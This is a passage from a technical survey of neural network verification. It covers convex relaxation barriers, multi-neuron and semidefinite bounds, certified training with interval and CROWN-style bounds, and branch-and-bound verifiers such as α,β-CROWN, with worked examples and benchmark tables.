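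| Training | ε | PGD attack | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Fast linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Linear bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Linear bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

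For the network trained on PGD attacks, the exact solver proved robustness for 65.63% of the images and the best triangle bound for only 38.41%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the property holds but no verifier in this family can prove it. Replacing the fast bound with the best one took an enormous amount of computation and gained only about ten percentage points. The gap to the exact solver nearly disappears for the networks trained on a linear bound, and Salman and colleagues note that the barrier may matter little if training can produce networks that suit the relaxation.

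The team also compared the largest ε that each method could certify with the smallest ε at which PGD found a counterexample. The PGD value was 1.5 to 5 times larger for MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, and less than 1.5 times larger for networks trained on the linear bound. The comparison used only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap may be due to the attack, since a better one could succeed at a smaller ε. The table is stronger evidence because it includes exact results.

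### Relaxing ReLUs together

In the example, the loss arises because the triangles treat a1 and a2 separately. Each ranges from −2 to 2, and these ranges alone would allow any pair in a square. But |a1| + |a2| is at most 2, so inputs can produce only the pairs in a diamond with half the square's area. No input reaches the square's corner (2, 2), where h1 + h2 equals 4, but a linear bound that must hold on the whole square has to allow for that value. On the diamond, h1 + h2 is at most 2, so relaxing both ReLUs together over the diamond gives the exact minimum margin of 0.5.

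Relaxing a layer's ReLUs jointly does not help if the verifier uses only a separate range for each ReLU's input. Salman and colleagues prove that, over such a box of inputs, the tightest convex relaxation of the whole layer is just the collection of separate triangle relaxations, one for each ReLU. To get tighter bounds from a joint relaxation, the verifier needs information about which combinations of inputs can occur.

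Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, built a verifier on this idea. Their framework, k-ReLU, jointly relaxes groups of k ReLUs in the same layer, and users can combine it with existing verifiers. A larger k can capture more links between units, but the number of possible mode combinations in a group doubles with each added ReLU.

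A verifier can also get past the barrier while still handling one ReLU at a time. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier* assumes that each ReLU is relaxed as a function of the single number a. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes it as a function of all the values that feed into a. In the example, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Likewise, h2 is at most 1 − x2. Adding the two bounds gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which again proves a margin of 0.5. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation algorithm based on such inequalities outperformed the best possible triangle bound.

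The main difficulty with joint relaxations is the number of groups and inequalities. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes joint bounds for only two or three selected units at a time. The method starts with DeepPoly's bounds, scores each unstable unit by how widely the network's output could still vary once that unit's mode is fixed, and selects the highest-scoring units from a single layer. The joint bounds limit sums and differences of the selected units' outputs, after subtracting a linear function of their inputs. Two units give 4 of these sums and differences, three give 20 and four would give 72. To tighten a bound, the method computes it separately for each combination of modes and keeps the weakest result, which is valid in every case. Linear programs then use the new inequalities to narrow the ranges of the other units.

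Shmuel and Katz added this to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, as a first step before its usual search. They tested it on 344 robustness problems for MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours each:

| Bounds at the start of the search | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 |
| Joint bounds for two or three selected units at a time | 301 |
| Joint bounds for nearly all unstable units | 94 |

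Computing joint bounds for nearly all units usually left too little time for the search. But on one network that multiplies some of its units together, this version solved all 36 problems, while the selective version solved 29. These counts are for a complete verifier with better starting bounds, so they do not show how many problems the joint bounds would settle without a search.

### Semidefinite and second-order cone relaxations

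Another group of methods links units through products of their values. The output h of a ReLU with input a is the only number that satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h(h − a) = 0. A semidefinite relaxation replaces every product of two quantities with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. If the variables equaled the products they replace, the matrix would have rank one, meaning that every row would be a multiple of a single row. The relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

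The small example shows what the products contribute. Let d1 = h1 − a1/2 and d2 = h2 − a2/2. The equation h(h − a) = 0 implies that d1² = a1²/4, and likewise for d2. Adding the two gives

d1² + d2² = (a1² + a2²)/4 = (x1² + x2²)/2 ≤ 1.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 have a sum of at most √2. So h1 + h2, which equals x1 + d1 + d2, is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The margin is therefore at least 0.086, which is enough for a proof. This is the best bound that the basic semidefinite relaxation can give here.

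For an input box of radius ε, the methods compare as follows:

| Relaxation | Lower bound on the margin | Proves robustness for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.5 − 4ε | 0.625 |
| Zonotopes, linear bounds or triangles | 2.5 − 3ε | 0.833 |
| Semidefinite | 2.5 − (1 + √2)ε | 1.036 |
| Both ReLUs together over the diamond | 2.5 − 2ε | 1.25 |

The triangle relaxation can be tighter than a semidefinite relaxation when a layer has only one unit, although a verifier can include both sets of constraints. The larger problem with semidefinite relaxations is running time, because the number of products grows with the square of the number of units.

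Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep only a few of the products. Their method starts with the triangles and adds at most 32 products per hidden layer, favouring unstable units with wide ranges and a strong influence on the margin. For each selected pair, it requires the square of the product variable to be no larger than the product of the two variables that stand for the squares. Solvers handle this second-order cone constraint much faster than a condition on the whole matrix.

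They compared the three kinds of relaxation on an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs in one hidden layer, at ε = 0.1. The linear relaxation proved robustness for 12.31% of the images, the cone relaxation for 52.31% and the semidefinite relaxation for 86.15%. PGD attacks failed on 90%, so the semidefinite result is close to the best possible. But the semidefinite relaxation averaged 329 minutes per image, compared with 19 seconds for the cone relaxation. Maleki and colleagues reduced the 329 minutes to 45, without losing any proofs, by trying the faster relaxations first for each rival class and speeding up the semidefinite step. The network had been trained with a semidefinite bound, which may have favoured the semidefinite verifier.

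The cone method's advantage over α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting, is less clear. In tests on networks with certified training, using samples of 200 or 300 images, the two methods were within three percentage points of each other wherever both finished. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on two other tests, but its graphics card had only 12 GiB.

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bring semidefinite bounds into backward substitution. They distinguish two kinds of loss. One comes from replacing the set of possible ReLU inputs with a larger set, as when the square replaces the diamond. The other comes from choosing poor linear bounds over that set. They show that all the loss in α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of the lower lines, comes from using a box as the larger set.

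This loss is especially large when the input set is a ball, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than the change in each coordinate. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues therefore keep both the box and the set that an affine layer produces from the ball, including that set's tilt. An exact treatment would require solving a large semidefinite problem at every step, so they use a stricter condition that a graphics card can check quickly. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, with a ball of radius 0.25, α-CROWN proved robustness for none of the test images. An earlier semidefinite version of CROWN, which did not keep the tilt, proved it for 33%. The new method proved it for 90.5%, in an average of 4.4 seconds and without case splitting.

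The earlier version does much better on networks whose training limits their Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. On one such MNIST network, it proved robustness for 81.5% of the images, compared with 84% for the new method. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers proved robustness for 77.5% of the images on that network, in a tenth of a second per image, but for none on the five networks trained without this restriction.

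## 2018 to 2020: networks trained to fit a loose bound

A bound that is too loose for most networks can still prove a great deal about networks trained to suit it. Certified training aims to produce such networks by including a verifier's bound in the loss, the number that training is designed to lower. Early evidence suggested that higher certified accuracy would require tighter bounds, even though these slow training.

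### Training on a linear bound

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) trained networks on a bound derived from the triangle relaxation. The best triangle bound is too slow to compute at each training step, so they used the dual problem and set its penalty weights with a simple formula instead of searching for the best ones. This still gives a valid lower bound, the same one that DeepZ gets from its parallel lines. Once the ranges of the hidden units are known, a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network computes the bound.

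Wong and Kolter turned the bound into a loss by replacing the network's scores with pessimistic ones. The correct class gets a score of 0, and every other class gets −m, where m is the lower bound on the correct class's margin over it. They proved that the loss computed from these scores is at least as high as the network's loss anywhere in the box, so lowering it also limits the worst-case loss.

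On MNIST with ε = 0.1, a network trained to fit a loose bound could be proved robust on 94.18% of the test images, and its ordinary accuracy was 98.20%. The same bound proved nothing about a network with ordinary training. But training to fit the bound took about five hours on one graphics card for 100 passes through the training images, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

Wong and Kolter also considered interval bounds but concluded that they were "not of particular use" for robust classification. In a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units, one output actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, but interval arithmetic gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47, more than 600 times as wide. Their conclusion was fair for random networks, but it left open what would happen if networks were trained to make the intervals narrow.

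### Training on intervals

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, trained large networks on bounds from abstract interpretation. One of the shapes they used was the plain box, and training with it is the same as interval bound propagation (IBP). *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) lists this work among those that had favoured tighter shapes, in this case zonotopes. Gowal and colleagues favoured the box instead, after changing the loss, the treatment of the last layer and the training schedule.

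Their procedure has four steps.

1. **Propagate the input box.** IBP computes a range for every hidden unit, starting from the box of radius ε around a training image.
2. **Form the worst-case scores.** The correct class gets the lowest score in its range and every rival gets the highest. In the small example with ε = 1, the correct class has 2.5 and the rival has 4, a margin of −1.5.
3. **Mix two losses.** The total is κ times the ordinary loss plus 1 − κ times the loss at the worst-case scores. With two classes, the standard cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). The example's ordinary margin of 2.5 gives 0.08, its worst-case margin of −1.5 gives 1.70, and κ = 1/2 gives a total of 0.89.
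4. **Raise ε gradually.** Training starts with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training. It then raises ε to its target while lowering κ to 1/2 or 0.

In the second step, Gowal and colleagues avoid a loss of precision by merging the last layer with the subtraction that gives the margin. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 1 and 2, the correct class scores 3h and a rival scores 2h. Bounding the two scores separately gives a margin of at least 3 − 4 = −1. Subtracting first gives a margin of 3h − 2h = h, which is at least 1. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.4, this change and the use of cross-entropy together raised the share of images that IBP could certify by about five percentage points.

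The gradual increase in ε matters much more. On MNIST, ε stayed at zero for the first 2,000 of 60,000 training steps and rose over the next 10,000. Without this schedule, no network at ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is what a network gets by predicting "1" for every digit. Gowal and colleagues also found that a target ε larger than the one used in testing often helped.

### How a network can adapt to its bound

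The small example shows how training can tighten a bound without making the network more robust. Give x2 an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

The true minimum margin over the square is 0.5 for every such w, because the maximum of h1 + h2 is still 2, reached at x1 = 1. But IBP's upper bound on each unit is 1 + w, so its lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2(1 + w) = 0.5 − 2w, which is −1.5 at w = 1. Training on the worst-case loss reduces w. Once w is below 0.25, the bound is positive and certifies the network on the square, and at w = 0 it equals the true minimum.

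At w = 0, the scores no longer depend on x2. If x2 helped to tell the classes apart on other inputs, the network has become easier to certify by discarding useful information.

Gowal and colleagues observed the same tightening while training a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units. They densely sampled its possible outputs and compared them with the interval box, which was very loose at the start and fitted more closely as training continued.

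### The results of 2018

To test how closely larger networks had adapted to the IBP bound, Gowal and colleagues certified each network with IBP alone and then with Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer encoding. The exact solver had ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that failed, they counted the image as not robust. The last column shows their best results from a faster version of Wong and Kolter's training, certified in the same way. All figures are shares of test images.

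| Data, ε | Ordinary accuracy, IBP training | Certified by IBP alone | Certified with exact solver | Linear-bound training, certified with exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% | 97.08% | 97.77% | 96.99% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.34% | 95.47% | 95.52% | 92.73% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34% | 91.79% | 91.95% | 73.08% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 98.34% | 84.99% | 85.12% | not given |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16% | 44.12% | 50.02% | 50.04% |
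| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49% | 31.56% | 32.04% | 20.79% |

In five of the six rows, the exact solver adds less than one percentage point to the result from IBP, which takes the time of two passes through the network. The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the solver adds about six points. That is also the only row where IBP training has no advantage over training on the linear bound, and another team had already published a better result for that setting, 53.89%.

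Networks trained on PGD attacks were again hard to certify. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, PGD attacks failed against the PGD-trained network on 96.27% of the images and against the IBP network on 93.88%. Yet the exact solver could not certify a useful level of accuracy for the PGD-trained network within its time limit.

IBP succeeded partly because it was fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with PGD attacks and two minutes with the linear bound. Gowal and colleagues could therefore train a network with 230,000 hidden units, too large for the linear method. They also made 3,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data with large batches. A shorter run of 350 passes with small batches certified 28.30% at ε = 8/255, about four points less than the longer run. But network size does not explain the whole lead, since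 IBP also did better on networks of equal size in every comparison except CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

The figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 needs a larger correction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, learned from Gowal's team that this network's training had included an extra loss on PGD attacks. Without that loss, certified accuracy was 27.09% with the exact solver. A rival method that trained a second network to choose the dual weights had reached 26.67% at a slightly smaller ε, so IBP alone roughly matched the best result from a tighter bound on this task.

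Certified networks also had much lower ordinary accuracy on harder data. On CIFAR-10, IBP training at 8/255 reached 49.49%, compared with 83.34% for ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues also trained on 64-by-64-pixel versions of the photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. At ε = 1/255 they certified 6.13% of the images, the first robustness proof on ImageNet to beat random guessing. However, the network's ordinary accuracy was only 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for ordinary training.

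### A fit to one particular bound

A network that suits intervals does not necessarily suit tighter methods. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks with IBP and then applied three incomplete verifiers to them:

| Data, ε | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN | Certified by Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.17% | 92.95% | 91.10% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.32% | 34.74% | 2.23% |
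| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.66% | 17.32% | 8.56% |

CROWN gives much better bounds than IBP on most networks, but it is not guaranteed to. One reason is that its lower line for an unstable ReLU can fall below zero, whereas IBP never allows a negative output. Anyone who had tested the second MNIST network only with Wong and Kolter's bound would have thought that almost nothing about it could be proved. An incomplete verifier can therefore return "unknown" because its method doesn't suit the network, even when a method that needs less computation can prove the property.

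*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* instead trains networks to be easier for an exact solver to verify. Its stability term uses interval arithmetic to find unstable units and penalises their instability, but it does not penalise a poor worst-case margin. Simpler changes to the weights gave most of the benefit. On an MNIST network trained on attacks at ε = 0.1, the solver proved robustness for 19 of 100 images with an hour per image. After a penalty on large weights during training and the removal of weights below 0.001, it proved robustness for 89.13% of the full test set with two minutes per image. Replacing ReLUs that rarely change mode raised this to 91.58%, and the stability term raised it to 94.33%. Across three values of ε, the term made the solver 4 to 13 times faster and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point.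 But at ε = 0.3 the solver proved robustness for only 80.68% of the test set, compared with 91.95% for IBP training. The method also gives no certified accuracy until the solver is run after training.

### CROWN-IBP: starting with a tighter bound

IBP training was hard to reproduce because it often diverged. At the start of training, the weights are close to random and the intervals are very wide, as in Wong and Kolter's example. The worst-case loss then mostly reflects the looseness of the bound, so it gives little useful guidance for training. In larger networks, the intervals can also grow very quickly from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues had suggested using a tighter bound early in training, and Zhang's team, which included two of them, developed this idea into CROWN-IBP.

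CROWN-IBP avoids CROWN's costly backward passes for the hidden units. It gets their ranges from IBP and runs backward passes only for the margins, of which there are nine for a ten-class problem. Its training loss uses a weighted average of two lower bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) · (IBP bound) + β · (CROWN-IBP bound)

The weighted average of the two bounds is a valid lower bound because both bounds are valid. In the small example, IBP gives −1.5 and CROWN-IBP gives −0.5, so β = 1/2 gives −1. Zhang and colleagues usually start with β = 1 and lower it to 0 as ε rises, so training uses the tighter CROWN-IBP bound in the unstable early phase and only the interval bound by the end.

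They compared the two methods on the largest of Gowal's architectures, trying three schedules for κ. The table gives the best certified accuracy for each method as of 2019, without an exact solver. All the figures use IBP bounds except the CROWN-IBP result at 2/255, which uses the CROWN-IBP bound.

| Data, ε | IBP training | CROWN-IBP training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.25% | 97.76% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.53% | 92.98% |
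| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.20% | 87.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.81% | 53.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.19% | 33.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.88% | 23.20% |

The largest gain is at 2/255, where the team kept β at 1 throughout and never trained on pure intervals. So a looser bound helps training mainly at larger ε. CROWN-IBP also raised ordinary accuracy from about 45% to 55% among CIFAR-10 networks with 30% certified accuracy at 8/255.

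Tests on 35 smaller architectures supported the claim that CROWN-IBP is more stable than IBP. When training used no ordinary loss and increased ε quickly, IBP failed to converge reliably on all of them, while CROWN-IBP did consistently better.

Zhang and colleagues also investigated why training on linear bounds did so badly at large ε. They trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 and tracked the norm of its second layer, meaning the largest sum of absolute weights feeding into any one unit. With linear-bound training, the norm did not grow, and after ε passed about 0.2 it shrank slightly while the certified error began to climb. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing and the error stayed fairly steady.

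They conjectured that linear bounds restrict the weights too much, leaving the network without enough capacity for the task. This is surprising because a larger weight norm also makes intervals widen faster, so interval training might be expected to keep the weights smaller. The evidence comes from one layer of one small network, and the small weights could as easily be a result of failed training as its cause. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) later proposed a different explanation, that tighter bounds often produce losses that jump or react sharply when the weights change.

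## 2018 to 2026: fast bounds inside an exact search

Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that even a loose bounding method can verify it. A verifier that receives a finished network can't change the weights, but it can split the problem into cases, because a bound that is too loose for the whole input set may be tight enough for part of it. Most complete verifiers now run a fast incomplete verifier on each case and split the cases it can't decide.

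### One search with replaceable parts

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that the exact solvers of 2017 were already using a version of branch and bound, a general optimisation method from 1960. The method keeps a list of open cases. For each case, it computes a lower bound on the minimum margin and looks for an input with a low margin. A positive lower bound closes the case, and an input with a negative margin is a counterexample and ends the search. Otherwise the method splits the case and continues. The property is proved once no open cases remain.

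This outline does not specify which open case to take next, how to split it, or how to compute the bounds. Reluplex splits the ReLUs that it has repaired too often, uses a relaxation looser than the triangle, and uses its repairs to search for counterexamples. Planet, another solver from 2017, uses the triangle relaxation but has no rule for preferring one ReLU over another. A mixed-integer optimiser splits on the switches that record each ReLU's mode.

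Bunel and colleagues could then swap parts between solvers. One version recomputes the ranges of the hidden units after every split, which shrinks the triangles of the ReLUs that remain unstable. Another splits the input box instead of the ReLUs. In some cases their combinations were almost 100 times faster than earlier solvers. Splitting the box worked well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so verifiers for image networks usually split ReLUs.

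### The small example as a search tree

With the linear bounds described earlier, the small example takes five bound computations:

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.5 | split on h1 |
| h1 off | 0.5 | closed |
| h1 on | −0.5 | split on h2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 0.5 | closed |
| h1 on, h2 on | 0.5 | closed |

If h1 is off, only h2 needs its upper line, and the margin is at least 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2. This bound is lowest at the corner (1, −1), where it equals 0.5. If h1 is on, it equals x1 + x2 exactly, but h2 still needs its upper line, and the bound becomes 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. At the corner (1, 1) this is −0.5, no better than before the split. Splitting this case on h2 removes the last relaxation. The tree's five nodes, three of which are leaves, match the five linear problems that the mixed-integer optimiser solved.

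Splitting the input can also finish in five nodes if the verifier halves the range of x1 twice. The bounds are then about 1.17 for x1 below 0, 0.7 for x1 between 0 and 0.5, and 0.1 for x1 above 0.5. A rule that always halves the longest side would cut x2 the second time. Both resulting pieces would have a bound of exactly 0, which is not enough, so the verifier would have to keep splitting. The choice of split therefore affects the size of the tree even in two dimensions.

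### Linear bounds on a graphics card

Verifiers usually bounded each case by solving a linear program, which an ordinary processor does one problem at a time. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the linear program with CROWN's backward substitution. Backward substitution consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics card can bound hundreds of cases together.

CROWN's fixed rule for choosing lower lines gave bounds that were too loose for this purpose. α-CROWN instead uses gradient steps to optimise the slope of each lower line, a number α between 0 and 1. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time.

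The slopes make no difference in the small example, whose margin uses only upper lines. A network that Xu and colleagues use for another purpose shows their effect. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. The property is that the output never falls below 0. Backward substitution replaces the first ReLU with its lower line αx and the second with its upper line (x + 1)/2:

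output ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2

The lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.5 − |α − 0.5|. CROWN's rule sets α to 1, which gives −1. Gradient steps move α to 0.5, which gives −0.5, the same as the triangle relaxation.

In deeper networks, α-CROWN can find tighter bounds than the linear programs that earlier verifiers solved. Those programs took the ranges l and u of the hidden units as fixed. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes in early layers, which can narrow the ranges in later layers and so shrink their triangles. The barrier that Salman and colleagues proved still holds, because their best triangle bound also used the tightest possible ranges.

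Xu and colleagues tested the method on three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs. For each problem, a verifier had one hour to determine whether perturbing an image could make the network give it one particular wrong label. The results below compare the method with BaBSR, a verifier from Bunel's group that solves linear programs. Both used the same basic rule for choosing splits.

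| Network and problems | Linear programs: mean time | Branches | Timeouts | α-CROWN: mean time | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 s | 585 | 0% | 12 s | 2,589 | 0% |
| Base, hard | 2,875 s | 1,843 | 35.2% | 634 s | 96,755 | 13.0% |
| Wide | 3,326 s | 455 | 50.3% | 375 s | 53,481 | 8.5% |
| Deep | 2,855 s | 365 | 54.0% | 82 s | 1,439 | 1.6% |

The faster verifier explored many more branches in every row. On the hard problems, it averaged less than a hundredth of a second per branch, compared with about 1.6 seconds for the linear programs. Another method that also runs on graphics cards solved the hard problems just as quickly, in 628 seconds, but needed 230 seconds on the deep network.

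The graphics card alone did not speed up the search. On the easy problems, bounding many cases in parallel with CROWN's fixed slopes took 587 seconds, slightly longer than the linear programs. Optimising the slopes without parallel cases took 94 seconds, and doing both took 12.

### Cases that no input satisfies

Fixing the modes of several ReLUs can produce a case that contains no inputs. Suppose a verifier splits both ReLUs in the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The output is exactly 0 when both are on or both are off. The other two cases contain no inputs because x would have to be both negative and non-negative.

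A linear program would detect the contradiction, but backward substitution replaces each ReLU according to its mode and then drops the condition on x. With the first ReLU off and the second on, the output becomes −x, and its lower bound over the whole interval is −1. No ReLUs are left to split, so the search cannot prove the property even though it is true.

Xu and colleagues used this example to prove that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete. They also proved that it becomes complete if a linear program checks for contradictions in the cases where every ReLU has a fixed mode. Their verifier used linear programs only when the search stalled or the list of open cases reached 12,000.

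*Beta-CROWN* (2021) removed the need for this check by including the split conditions in the bound. Each condition gets a Lagrange multiplier β, a number that is zero or more. In the contradictory case above, one of the conditions is x ≤ 0. Adding βx to the output can only lower it wherever the condition holds, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the output in that case:

−x + βx = (β − 1)x ≥ −|β − 1|

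At β = 1 the bound is 0, which is enough to verify this case. The verifier finds good values of β by gradient steps, as it does for the slopes. The paper proves that branch and bound with these bounds is complete.

Completeness also requires a bound that becomes exact once every ReLU has a fixed mode. Interval arithmetic lacks this property, and in the small example it still gives a bound of −1.5 with both ReLUs on. A verifier that used only intervals and split only ReLUs would never prove that network robust.

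### The search in order

α,β-CROWN is the verifier that combines these methods. It works in the following order.

1. **Attack.** The verifier looks for a counterexample with an adversarial attack, and stops if it finds one.
2. **Bound the whole input set.** If α-CROWN's lower bound is positive, the proof is finished.
3. **Choose splits.** The verifier takes a batch of open cases and picks an unstable ReLU to split in each.
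4. **Bound the new cases in parallel.** Each split gives one case with the ReLU on and one with it off. The verifier adjusts α and β to raise the lower bounds of all of them.
5. **Repeat.** The verifier discards every case with a positive bound and returns to step 3. It stops when no cases remain, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out.

For ReLU networks, this procedure is complete given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, because the ReLUs have finitely many combinations of modes and each combination leaves a linear problem.

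According to *Beta-CROWN*, its search was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, CROWN's bounds alone proved robustness for 1.0% of the test images, and the search, which adds splitting, raised this to 70.5%. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier that relaxes several ReLUs together but does not split, proved robustness for fewer than half of the images.

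### Loose bounds and large trees

A modern complete verifier therefore runs an incomplete one many times, and the number of runs depends on how loose the incomplete verifier's bound is. For example, a network made of k copies of the small network, each with its own two inputs, has a margin of 2k + 0.5 minus the sum of all the hidden units. The true minimum of this margin is 0.5 for every k, but the relaxation's lower bound is too low by 1 for each copy, so the bound at the root of the search tree is 0.5 − k.

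The verifier can close a case only when the splits have removed the loss from every copy. One copy needs three leaves, so k copies need 3^k. Ten copies have only 20 ReLUs, but their tree has 59,049 leaves. If the verifier were given the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 for each copy, it could prove the property without splitting.

An inequality like this is called a cutting plane. Every real input satisfies it, but it cuts off some of the points the relaxation had wrongly allowed. GCP-CROWN, introduced by Zhang, Wang and colleagues in 2022, adds cutting planes to bound propagation by giving each one its own multiplier. A mixed-integer optimiser generates the cutting planes on the CPU while the GPU searches the tree. GCP-CROWN verified twice as many problems on one CIFAR-10 benchmark as the best tool in the 2021 competition. A successor from 2024, BICCOS, derives cutting planes from cases the search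 has already shown to contain no counterexample. If z1 = 1 and z2 = 0 is such a case, the verifier can add z1 ≤ z2 to rule out that combination elsewhere in the tree.

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues also introduced MN-BaB in 2022, a complete verifier that uses multi-neuron relaxations to reduce the number of cases it has to check. They reported certification gains of up to 28%. Bounding neurons jointly helps only if it saves more time than it takes, which is why Shmuel and Katz's version of Marabou did best overall when it computed joint bounds for only a few selected neurons.

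### Choosing which ReLU to split

The order of the splits can greatly change the size of the search tree, even when the bounding method stays the same. BaBSR's rule, which many later verifiers adopted, estimates with little computation how much each split would raise the lower bound, then picks the ReLU with the highest score. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, uses these scores to make a shortlist, then computes the bounds that result from each shortlisted split before choosing one.

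*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* tries two levels of splits instead of one, but only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice duplicates the most work. In Marabou, it scores a split as ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other ReLUs that become stable in each branch. This favours balanced splits. Nine in one branch and one in the other give a score of about 0.8, while five in each give about 2.3.

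With lookahead added to BaBSR's rule, Marabou solved 47 instead of 30 of 235 problems based on patterns of active units, but only 36 when one depth parameter was changed from 5 to either 4 or 6. On four MNIST networks with 500 problems each, the change ranged from one fewer problem solved to nine more. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved only two more problems across six networks, but it made the search 15% to 24% faster on the proofs that needed splitting. Lookahead also adds a fixed amount of time, so it slowed one easy problem from 0.2 seconds to 2.5, though it cut a hard one from 538 seconds to 66.

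When the linear lower bound fails to prove the property, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) takes the input that minimises the bound. If the real network violates the property at that input, the input is a counterexample. If not, the verifier measures how far each ReLU's linear bound is from the ReLU itself there, and how strongly that gap affects the margin.

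In the small example, the first lower bound is 0.5 − x1. Their rule picks x1 = 1 and, since x2 doesn't affect the bound, sets x2 to its lower limit of −1. The real margin at this point is 0.5, so the point is not a counterexample. The upper line for h1 gives 1 where the real unit outputs 0, while the line for h2 is exact, so the verifier splits on h1. In the branch where h1 is on, the new minimum is at (1, 1), and the gap there comes entirely from h2.

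Splitting the ReLU with the widest input range can be a poor choice. Li and colleagues compare two equally weighted ReLUs, one with inputs from −2 to 18 and the other with inputs from −4 to 4. When their inputs are 8 and 0, the upper lines are too high by 1 and 2 respectively. A rule based on width would split the first ReLU, although the second causes twice the error at that point. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that choosing splits by this error reduced both tree size and verification time compared with established rules.

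### Skipping cases and reusing old ones

Bounds usually rise along a path through the tree, so a verifier does not have to compute all of them. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, split several ReLUs at once, then look for the depth at which the bound turns positive. One version doubles its step size until it passes that depth, then finds the exact depth by binary search. Another predicts the depth from how quickly the bound has been rising.

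In α,β-CROWN, a split does not always raise the bound, because the slopes of the lower lines can change afterwards. Ren and colleagues tested five networks, with tree sizes from 163 to 2,535, and found that a case's bound was lower than its parent's in at most 3.4% of comparisons. On 500 problems, skipping cases reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

A verifier can also reuse results from earlier problems. For example, finding the largest ε at which a network is robust requires checking the same network and image many times. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record each combination of ReLU modes that the verifier has shown to contain no counterexample. That combination also contains no counterexample in a smaller box, so the record remains valid when ε decreases. Even a check that finds a counterexample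 can leave useful records from the cases it ruled out first.

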